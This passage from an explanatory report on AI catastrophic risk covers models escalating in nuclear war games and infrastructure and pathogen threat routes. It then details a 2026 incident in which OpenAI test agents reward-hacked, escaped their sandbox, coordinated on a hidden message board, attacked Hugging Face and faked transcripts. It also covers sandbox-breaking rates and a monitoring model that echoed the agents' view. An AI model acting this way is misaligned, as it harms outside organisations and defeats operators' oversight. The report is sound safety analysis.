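In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) favour imitation as the explanation. They note that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, while much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts for private meetings that are missing from the models' training data. This would help explain why Payne's players never conceded anything. League and Dawson give a cruder example of imitation from another set of games, in which an AI-run France always invaded Russia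 in 1812, whatever else had happened.

Even if these explanations are right, the models could still be misaligned. In a game, a player told to win may use any move the rules allow, but a government that asked a model how to settle a border dispute on favourable terms would almost certainly not want a nuclear war. A model that recommended one would be ignoring a limit its user took for granted, which is close to Barak's bounded misalignment. A habit of escalation learned from Cold War books would also be misalignment if nobody had intended it. The simulations do not provide good evidence that models start wars for secret purposes of their own, but the paths to war described here do not require such purposes.

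### Prompts, human checks and stakes

Rivera and colleagues warned that the details of their prompts probably affected the results, and later work has confirmed how much such details can matter. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate by eight percentage points but had no significant effect on most models. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models were much less likely to recommend a strike when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

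The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five attempts agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. This inconsistency makes the models hard to characterise. It is also dangerous, because a leader who asks only once may not realise that asking again could produce the opposite advice.

Most of these simulations also left out the people who would stand between a model and a weapon. Xu and colleagues included a supervisor, but the supervisor's commands did not always prevent a launch. A physical lock that the model could not open would be a stronger check than an order. It is harder to design a check on a model's advice. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials short of time will follow a model's recommendations with so little thought that the model is effectively in charge. There is little evidence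 either way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public used an algorithm's advice to identify targets, and it describes research on over-reliance in military settings as limited.

Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model that recognises a game has no obvious reason to avoid nuclear weapons, so Payne's results may exaggerate the danger. League and Dawson note that war games also give human players a strong bias towards action. In safety tests, recognising the test can instead make a model look less dangerous, as when Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people less often after concluding that it was in a test. A comparison with human players would help, but neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues made one. Lamparth and colleagues did, though with models that are now old and a game that had no nuclear options.

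### Where AI stands in nuclear and military decisions

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. China publicly agreed to the principle with the United States in November 2024. The researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step.

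Progress since then has been modest. Pravda.ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the three countries discussed an agreement in November 2026 around a summit in Shenzhen. It also says that no nuclear-armed state supported a December 2025 UN General Assembly resolution calling for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems, because they considered the wording too vague.

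A promise about who decides to launch would prevent a government from connecting a model directly to its missiles. It would not cover the information leaders read before they decide, which AI is starting to help prepare. American early-warning systems are already partly automated, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects AI to affect how they process, verify and present information as the United States modernises them. Scharre and Depp say that nuclear uses of AI are currently a low priority for the Pentagon, although it is adding AI to the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. It is mainly interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and has used it for intelligence and planning in operations in Iran. Bad advice from a model could therefore do harm soonest in conventional war, and a conventional war between nuclear powers could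 become a nuclear one.

Some governments may also be tempted to give automated systems more control. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator if an attack destroyed the leadership. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested how more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 citizens reacted to a more aggressive use of automation, according to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*. In their scenario, Russia attacked Estonia and threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. The politicians were about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence when an automated system controlled Russia's response. The effect was moderate, but it gives states a reason to automate their threats or pretend to have done so.

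Outsiders would struggle to tell the difference, and even a government that inspected its own system could not be sure how the system would behave. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model's military decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed country to review its systems with AI in mind. To cover the risks described here, those reviews would have to include the software that writes the briefings as well as anything connected to a launcher.

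## Infrastructure collapse and released pathogens

A misaligned AI system could also do the damage itself, without an army acting on its advice, by bringing down the infrastructure a society depends on or releasing a pathogen. Attacking infrastructure mostly requires skill and access, and AI systems are gaining skill quickly. Making a pathogen also requires a laboratory, materials, and people or robots to do the work.

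### What it takes to bring down infrastructure

An AI system trying to disrupt power grids, hospitals or payment systems from outside would have to know how they work, break into the computers that run them, pay for its own computing power and avoid notice until it was ready. It could do most of this over a network, so it would need little human help. Expert knowledge used to be the hardest of these requirements to meet, but AI is making it easier to get. Well-defended systems are still hard to break into, though an agent that already operates the equipment has access from the start. Lasting damage is also hard to cause, because engineers can usually restore software within days or weeks.

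The damage can spread well beyond the part that the system touches. In a cascading failure, the loss of one component overloads others, which then fail as well. Suppose five identical power lines can each carry 100 units of electricity and each is carrying 85. If one fails, the other four have to share its load, which takes each of them to about 106, so they fail too. At 75 units per line, the same loss would take the others to only 94, and the grid would hold. With n identical lines, one failure starts a cascade if

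load per line > capacity × (n − 1) / n

Real grids are less regular than this, but operators keep spare capacity for the same reason. A heatwave uses up that capacity, which makes it an especially bad time for an agent to make a mistake.

In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while faulty alarm software left the operators unaware of the problem. The failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power, some for four days. Researchers estimated that the blackout caused about 90 deaths in New York City.

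Failures also pass between different kinds of infrastructure. Water pumps and phone networks need electricity, and the crews who restore electricity need phones. If each failure causes R more on average, and R is below 1, a single initial failure eventually grows to

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

If each failure causes R further failures on average, one initial failure leads to an average total of two failures when R is 0.5, and ten when R is 0.9. When R is above 1, the cascade can keep growing until nothing is left to break. An AI system that caused faults in hundreds of places at once would start hundreds of these cascades, and it might also raise R, because repair crews could not be everywhere.

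### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

The NotPetya attack of June 2017, which did not involve AI, gives some idea of the damage an infrastructure collapse could do. Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program disguised as ransomware, through the update system of Ukrainian accounting software. Ukraine was the target, but the program spread by itself to companies around the world. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days. Recovery might have taken much longer, but a power cut in Ghana had happened to disconnect one server, preserving data that Maersk had lost everywhere else. The White House put the worldwide damage at $10 billion. There are no confirmed deaths, though a hospital group in Pennsylvania postponed operations and the drug company Merck had to borrow vaccine doses from a government stockpile.

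The second incident, an accident, began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, according to Microsoft, and technicians had to repair many by hand. Ten days later, CrowdStrike said about 99% of its Windows software was running again. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the outage had directly cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, but could not tell how many patients were harmed.

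Each incident resembles a way that a misaligned system could fail. NotPetya spread far beyond its makers' intended target. CrowdStrike's software, like the hypothetical grid agent, did its damage through access that customers had willingly given it. Neither incident came close to meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm, since even NotPetya would have had to cost about twenty times as much.

Both recoveries were fairly quick because the hardware still worked and the power stayed on. Recovery would take much longer after damage to large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. It would also take much longer if the attacking system, unlike NotPetya, could adapt and keep breaking in as engineers made repairs.

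### How well AI systems can break in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures a model's cyber skill by its time horizon, the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year.

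Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat that trend. They did so well on the longest tasks, which would take an expert up to 12 hours, that the test can no longer measure them properly. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, which makes scores comparable but understates what the models can do.

In AISI's tests of longer attacks, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts. However, the model started with access to each network, and AISI notes that these simulations lack the active defenders and security tools of a well-protected organisation.

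OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's first model to reach "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its *Preparedness Framework*. In tests on real software, the company's experts gave Astra a goal and then supervised it only for safety. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a widely used browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to take control of a well-protected operating system.

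The security company Irregular found clearer limits when it tested Astra for OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it never succeeded against a fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular may have defined "hardened" more strictly than OpenAI did, or given the model less time and computing power.

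None of these tests shows that a model could black out a country. Besides breaking into computers, the model would have to disrupt many operators at once and keep them from recovering.

A model's capability is also a poor guide to whether it would attack anything without orders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats such attacks as a separate danger, warning that a misaligned model could cause cyber harm "even in the absence of a malicious user". In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Anthropic's models have improved similarly. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on tests in a deliberately weakened enclosure, where most tasks were impossible without breaking out.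 Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the enclosure in 3.1% of cases, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, so their behaviour in real work could be worse.

These results come from the best-guarded models, but less guarded ones are not far behind. NIST, the US standards agency, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on AISI's simulated attack on a company. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. If a downloaded model had a dangerous fault, its developer could not monitor or recall every copy.

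### Whether AI will favour the defenders

In an essay on Windows on Theory, Barak expects AI to help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. He argues that software is insecure partly because companies earn more from new features than from fixing bugs, and because other people are often the ones harmed by a break-in. Hospitals and city halls may also be unable to afford staff who install every update and watch the network. If AI makes programming nearly free, companies will no longer have to choose between features and fixes, and even a small charity could have AI agents guarding its systems day and night. In the longer term, AI could help prove mathematically that important programs behave as they should. Barak accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner, which could make the next few years worse.

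There is some early support for this. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of testing the Firefox browser with newer Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Yet Mythos 5.2 did about twice as well at finding them as the version before it, so bugs remain. Firefox also has a skilled team that can send users a fix within days, while some industrial equipment runs for decades on software that operators can't easily update without shutting down a plant.

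The argument is weaker for misaligned systems than for hackers, because the defender's own AI may be the source of the danger. A security agent needs deep access to the systems it protects, as CrowdStrike's software did. Barak suggests that defenders could protect many different systems partly by securing and updating one common layer of AI. That would speed up fixes, but a fault in that layer could affect every hospital and power company that used it. Barak also hopes that well-meaning organisations will have more computing power than attackers, but a misaligned model could be running on those organisations' computers.

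AI defence could therefore make criminal attacks less common but a shared failure more damaging. Using several unrelated security systems, and sending updates to a few customers first, would limit that damage.

### What it takes to release a pathogen

To make and release a pathogen, an AI system would need biological knowledge, a laboratory, the right materials, money, hands-on skill and probably months in which nobody became suspicious. It might earn or steal the money, and much of the knowledge is now easy to get. The materials, the laboratory and above all the hands-on skill are harder to obtain. Barak thinks these physical obstacles help explain why biological attacks are very rare while cyberattacks are common, although he also thinks missing information is more likely to be the main obstacle for biological weapons than for other weapons.

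AI models already do very well on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on questions about fixing failed experiments in their own specialities. GPT-6 Astra scored 56% on a similar set, where the experts averaged 22%. Models can also help novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with access to AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

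The difference nearly disappears in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through harmless tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus. Half could use the best models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and the other half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

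AI did seem to help a little. In the group with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and participants tended to get further before they failed. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also starts from the difficulty that an untrained person usually lacks skill more than knowledge.

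These trials were designed to study human attackers, so their results apply only roughly to a misaligned AI. Some of the novices did badly because they did not know what to ask. An AI following its own plan would not need to be asked the right question, and it could try to hire or deceive trained biologists instead of using novices. It would still need to recognise its own mistakes, which the models in the trial often failed to do. The trial is also more than a year old, and models have improved greatly since.

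Robots could eventually do some of the laboratory work now done by people. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote instructions for joining pieces of DNA, which a laboratory robot carried out successfully. This was one routine step in a well-equipped laboratory. An AI system trying to work in secret would need robots for many more steps, along with someone to load them, repair them and notice when a sample looked wrong.

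Experts get more help from the models, but the results are still flawed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biological problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. No plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

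Inventing a new pathogen would be harder than copying a known one. OpenAI rates Astra's biological capability as "High", one level below "Critical", and the model fell short of provisional thresholds on all four of the company's new or retained tests of advanced biological prediction. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that specialised biological models also have trouble with cases unlike their training data, including the effects of mutations in viruses. For known viruses, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites evidence that current models can accurately guide someone through rebuilding one from synthetic DNA. The laboratory trial showed that accurate guidance is only part of the work, but such guidance makes it more important to control the supply of DNA.

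### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies, which gives those companies a chance to stop a dangerous project early. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the order comes from a terrorist, an AI system or an employee deceived by an AI system.

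Screening of gene orders has mostly been voluntary. The main industry group says its members have about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes, which leaves about a fifth outside its rules. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. Companies that do screen can also miss dangerous orders. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled test orders that good screening should have stopped.

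AI may make screening easier to evade. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tests whether models can plan ways around it. A version of Astra trained not to refuse requests scored 0.728 out of 1, almost the same as its predecessor. But one of its answers was the first to get full marks on both of SecureBio's criteria. Expert reviewers were unsure whether it would work in practice.

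Customer checks may be the harder part for an AI system acting alone, since it would need to pass as a real laboratory with a plausible reason for its order. An agent that already handles purchasing for a biology company would have much less trouble. Screening also doesn't cover pathogens that a laboratory already stores.

### Why a misaligned system would release a pathogen

The worst case described in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, is a new pandemic created by either a misaligned AI system or a bad actor. The two may need similar abilities, but a terrorist may want people to die, while a misaligned system would probably release a pathogen only by mistake or because the deaths served some other goal.

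In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a fictional AI called Sable creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and access to physical resources. Barak considers this less realistic than a story in which AI systems become dangerous over several generations, because Sable's story relies more on a sudden jump in ability. A system might also release a pathogen to weaken the people trying to shut it down.

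Both plans could easily backfire. An AI system depends on people to run power stations, replace broken chips and keep datacentres cool, and a severe pandemic would keep many of them at home. A pathogen would also act too slowly to help a system that expected its operator to replace it within days. Threatening to release a pathogen could be useful for extortion, but releasing it would work less well than cutting off a water supply, because the system could not reverse the release in return for a concession.

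An AI system would therefore most plausibly release a pathogen deliberately if it no longer needed people, or mistakenly believed that it didn't. Such a system would probably be trying to take over, so the resulting deaths would count as a catastrophe short of takeover only if the attempt failed. Few scenarios of deliberate release fit that description, though Carlsmith's story of a rogue AI that kills 50 million people is one.

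An AI agent could also release a pathogen by mistake, without any such motive. For example, an agent that manages an automated vaccine laboratory might earn a higher score for finishing experiments quickly. It could learn to skip a slow test of the air filters, just as the fictional hospital agent removed a safety check. The agent would not need to know how to make a pathogen, because the laboratory would already have one.

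Humans have made errors like this. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, reportedly after workers removed a clogged filter and failed to replace it, and at least 66 people died. In 1977, a strain of influenza that had disappeared two decades earlier returned and killed an estimated 700,000 people. Many virologists suspect that a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial reintroduced it. Few laboratories would now let an AI agent control their containment equipment. A mechanical interlock the agent could not override would also prevent many such accidents.

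### Steinhardt's four scenarios

In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt described four scenarios that cover infrastructure and pathogens. He assumed a future AI system with superhuman skill at programming, hacking, persuasion and the theory of protein design. It could copy itself, share what its copies learned, think five times as fast as a person and plan at least as well as one. His median estimate was that such a system would exist in 2035, though he thought everything except the planning ability was plausible by 2030.

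Most of the scenarios begin with what Steinhardt calls an unwanted drive, a consistent pattern of behaviour that pushes the world towards an outcome nobody wanted.

| Scenario | Unwanted drive | Route to harm | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | To acquire information | The system hacks computers to run more copies of itself, then disrupts power, communications and defence systems to avoid shutdown | Misalignment |
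| Economic competition | To make money and disempower competitors | A company's AI sells household robots that can secretly make a toxin, then uses them as an army | Misalignment, made worse by competition |
| Cyberattack gone wrong | To copy itself and gain computing power | A government's hacking system spreads beyond its target and disables digital devices worldwide | Misuse that leads to misalignment |
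| Supervirus | None | Terrorists use a stolen biology model and a few trained biologists to develop a virus over two years | Misuse |

In the first scenario, developers train a model to look for information when a task requires it. A curious user then pushes it to collect every fact it can find about physics and leaves it running for weeks. Each search makes another more likely, because the model continues the pattern of its own past behaviour, until the drive to search overwhelms its safety training. The model hacks into computers to work faster. Once it has about 2,600 copies running at human speed, it can do 50 years of thinking in a week. When it predicts that people will try to stop it, it attacks the infrastructure they would use.

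For each scenario, Steinhardt gave a 3% to 20% probability that something like it would be *possible*, given a system this capable. The chance that it would happen is lower:

P(it happens) = P(possible) × P(a system tries, if possible) × P(it succeeds, if it tries)

If those probabilities were 10%, 10% and 50%, for example, the result would be 0.5%. Steinhardt considered the economic and cyberattack scenarios the most plausible, followed by information gathering and then the supervirus.

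He also found hacking and biological weapons harder than he had expected after examining the details, which moderately lowered his estimate of overall risk. One problem was computing power. He calculated that 2,500 copies would need about 10^18 operations per second. Engineers told him that spreading a large model across hacked home computers might leave only a thousandth of their power usable, which would raise the requirement to 10^21. His highest estimate for a network of hacked computers was just under 10^20. In his story, the computing power could also come from smaller datacentres, which he considered more likely.

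The two biologists he consulted leaned towards thinking the supervirus scenario was infeasible, partly because its makers could not keep testing new versions on people. They thought other scenarios, which he did not describe, could more plausibly lead to a virus that killed 1% to 10% of humanity.

Steinhardt's assumption about hacking has largely come true, and sooner than he expected. Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in major software without human guidance, though it still fails against the best-protected targets. Long-term planning has improved too, since Astra's attack on the browser took more than a day and could involve up to 64 agents working together. Judging by Astra's results, his assumption about protein design has not come true in general-purpose models. The tests described here do not measure persuasion or whether copies can share what they learn.

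The beginning of the cyberattack scenario also looks more realistic than it did in 2023. According to AISI, agents in a routine cyber test in July 2026 took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Unlike those in Steinhardt's scenario, these agents did not spread from computer to computer.

His cyberattack scenario is the closest of the four to a catastrophe short of takeover, but its ending is too severe, because the AI keeps finding new ways into digital devices and people permanently lose the use of them. In a milder version, people lose the use of their devices for a month, many die when hospitals and supply chains fail, and engineers eventually rebuild the systems from clean copies. The NotPetya cyberattack also made devices unusable, without any AI.

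### Which route is easier, and which is deadlier

An AI system would need less capability and less motive to cause an infrastructure collapse than to cause a pandemic deliberately. Models can already do much of the technical work of an attack on infrastructure, and a system that operates the infrastructure may not need to attack it. A badly chosen objective or a faulty update could be enough. A deliberate pandemic would require a long project in the physical world and an unusual reason to start it. An accidental release would require little motive or skill, but only an AI system with authority over a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens could cause one.

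A released pathogen could kill far more people than an infrastructure collapse. The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, whereas the 2003 blackout killed perhaps a hundred people and nobody has confirmed a death from NotPetya. If each person infected with a virus infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. An infrastructure cascade can also grow quickly, but it can break only a limited number of components, and engineers can usually begin repairs within hours.

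A blackout that covered a continent and lasted for months could kill nearly as many people as a pandemic, because water, food and medicine would run out. To cause one, an AI system would probably have to destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace or keep sabotaging repairs. Either would take much more skill, and usually more motive, than the smaller failures that make infrastructure an easier route to catastrophe than pathogens.

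## Agents that breached real systems and what risk reviews concluded

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. The attack is the best-documented case of misaligned agents harming outsiders, because OpenAI published a detailed technical report and let outside researchers read the agents' reasoning.

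### The Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent is given a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in an enclosure that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and prevent them from contacting one another. It had also turned off the safeguards that block dangerous hacking in its products, to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

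Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's testing, and agents stuck on tasks like these began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them started leaving notes for other agents in a shared internal service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which a Redwood Research employee helped carry out, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board by 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

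Some agents also found a way onto the internet. On 10 July, one found publicly exposed Hugging Face login details and shared them on the board. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually did so on 41 of the machines that process its datasets, and they downloaded four private collections of code. Within 13 hours of taking control of their first machine, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

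OpenAI thinks the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym, and they believed that a second check of their transcripts would fail any agent that had obtained the flag by the wrong route. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, which would mean the agents attacked a real company to get past a check that was not running.

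### Why so many agents joined

The agents' instructions said that only the intended flaw counted. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but took part anyway because they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents active on the board around when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

That rate applies to the agents that found the board, which were usually the ones already trying to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of them. An agent was unlikely to find the board, but if it did, it would probably do what the others there were doing.

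Some agents even ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others useful information, often after a "recruiter" agent had pressured them. This is odd behaviour for a system that optimises only for its own score. OpenAI says this happened because it had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and they carried the habit over to unapproved channels.

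The agents also made rules for one another, including holds and vetoes. One noted that the board had not prohibited using certain cloud credentials outside Hugging Face, and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. Another announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead. These agents seem to have treated the group's permission as a substitute for their operator's. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, agents in teams instead often treated a safety problem as somebody else's job.

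OpenAI traces much of this to training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly, and training rewarded it for succeeding. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

This was reward hacking, and the agents also sought power in the sense used here, because they took access that nobody meant them to have. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created on OpenAI's own systems. Neither investigation describes any plan to gain control over people, so the behaviour resembles Barak's bounded misalignment. Barak hoped that such models could monitor one another, assuming they would share no secret plan, but these agents built a shared plan within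 days.

METR ran into the monitoring problem itself. It had far too much material to read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the analysis. The model's analysis often reflected the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no outright lies in the analysis but was not confident it would have noticed them.

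The attacking agents also learned to fake records of their own actions. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, always in small tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and METR saw no sign that they were trying to fool people. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on, although METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given it.

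### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In May, agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another, including "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided they did not need to stop it. A week later, the agents used the shared service so heavily that it crashed. Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the new message board appeared the next day.

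Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI prompted a new investigation, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July. By 25 July, it had stopped all use and training of the research model.

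Many of the agents' runs ended at about the start of 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July, a week before the operator knew about the attack.

The agents did limited damage. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions. The agents had reached internal credentials, a database and five customer datasets that appeared to be related to test material. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it had released. A malicious change could have spread to its users, as NotPetya did.

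### Restrictions defeated and restrictions missing

The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to search its records for others. In September, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that outside researchers had found further cases. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

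By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Not all of these cases were break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, which OpenAI still considers the most severe it has found. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* quotes OpenAI as saying that some models had used internet access in unintended ways or "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". The total may rise because OpenAI is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data.

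In the Hugging Face breach, the agents had to defeat OpenAI's controls to reach outside systems. In other cases, agents already had internet access. OpenAI gave one agent web access during training in May, and when the agent could not find a protein data file it needed, it used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for the file. In the Anthropic tests mentioned earlier, a supposed simulation was connected to the internet by mistake.

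Working around a restriction is stronger evidence of misalignment, because the agent has usually recognised a limit and decided to get past it. The Anthropic cases are weaker evidence, because Claude may have believed its targets were simulated. The case of the OpenAI agent looking for the protein file falls in between, because the agent had permission to use the web but not someone else's account.

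The distinction matters less to the people whose computers the agents attack, because they suffer the same harm either way. An open connection may even pose the greater risk of catastrophes short of takeover, since it lets a system do damage without the skill to escape. An open connection is also easier to fix, because testers can check whether a machine has internet access but cannot easily check for undiscovered flaws.

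In the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. This figure gives a better idea of frequency than OpenAI's notifications do, because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. The rate is high for a routine test, but it comes from hacking tests, in which the agents' job is to break into things, and it would be a mistake to apply it to an agent that books flights or balances accounts. The problem affects more than one developer. The institute's incident involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and METR notes that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards.

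### From stolen data to mass casualties

No deaths are known to have resulted from these incidents, and the known damage is far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. One objection to the laboratory experiments is that researchers wrote the stories to tempt the models. That objection does not apply to these incidents. Nobody designed ExploitGym to tempt agents into attacking Hugging Face, and the agents carried out the attack for a test score even though they knew it was wrong.

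One obstacle to such agents killing thousands of people is their choice of target. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they expected to find something useful there, and few tasks would give an agent the same reason to attack a hospital or a power company. However, they also took over a computer that somebody had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and used it to relay their traffic. An agent that picks its relays for convenience could take over a machine that does something important, and it might not recognize this or treat it as a reason to stop.

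An agent can also break a system without attacking it. The agents that crashed OpenAI's internal service in early July did so just by using it too heavily. If agents overloaded a hospital's records system in the same way, some patients might die while staff worked from paper. For thousands to die, this would have to happen at a great many hospitals at once, or to a system whose failure kills people quickly, and none of the 2026 incidents came close to that.

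It is also unclear whether the agents would have continued if they had known that lives were at stake. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded that question from the investigation. An agent willing to steal data might refuse to endanger a patient, and the laboratory tests of blackmail and cancelled rescues suggest that models differ greatly in their willingness to harm people. Refusal would protect people only when the agent understood the danger, so it would not prevent harm from an agent that crashed a server by accident.

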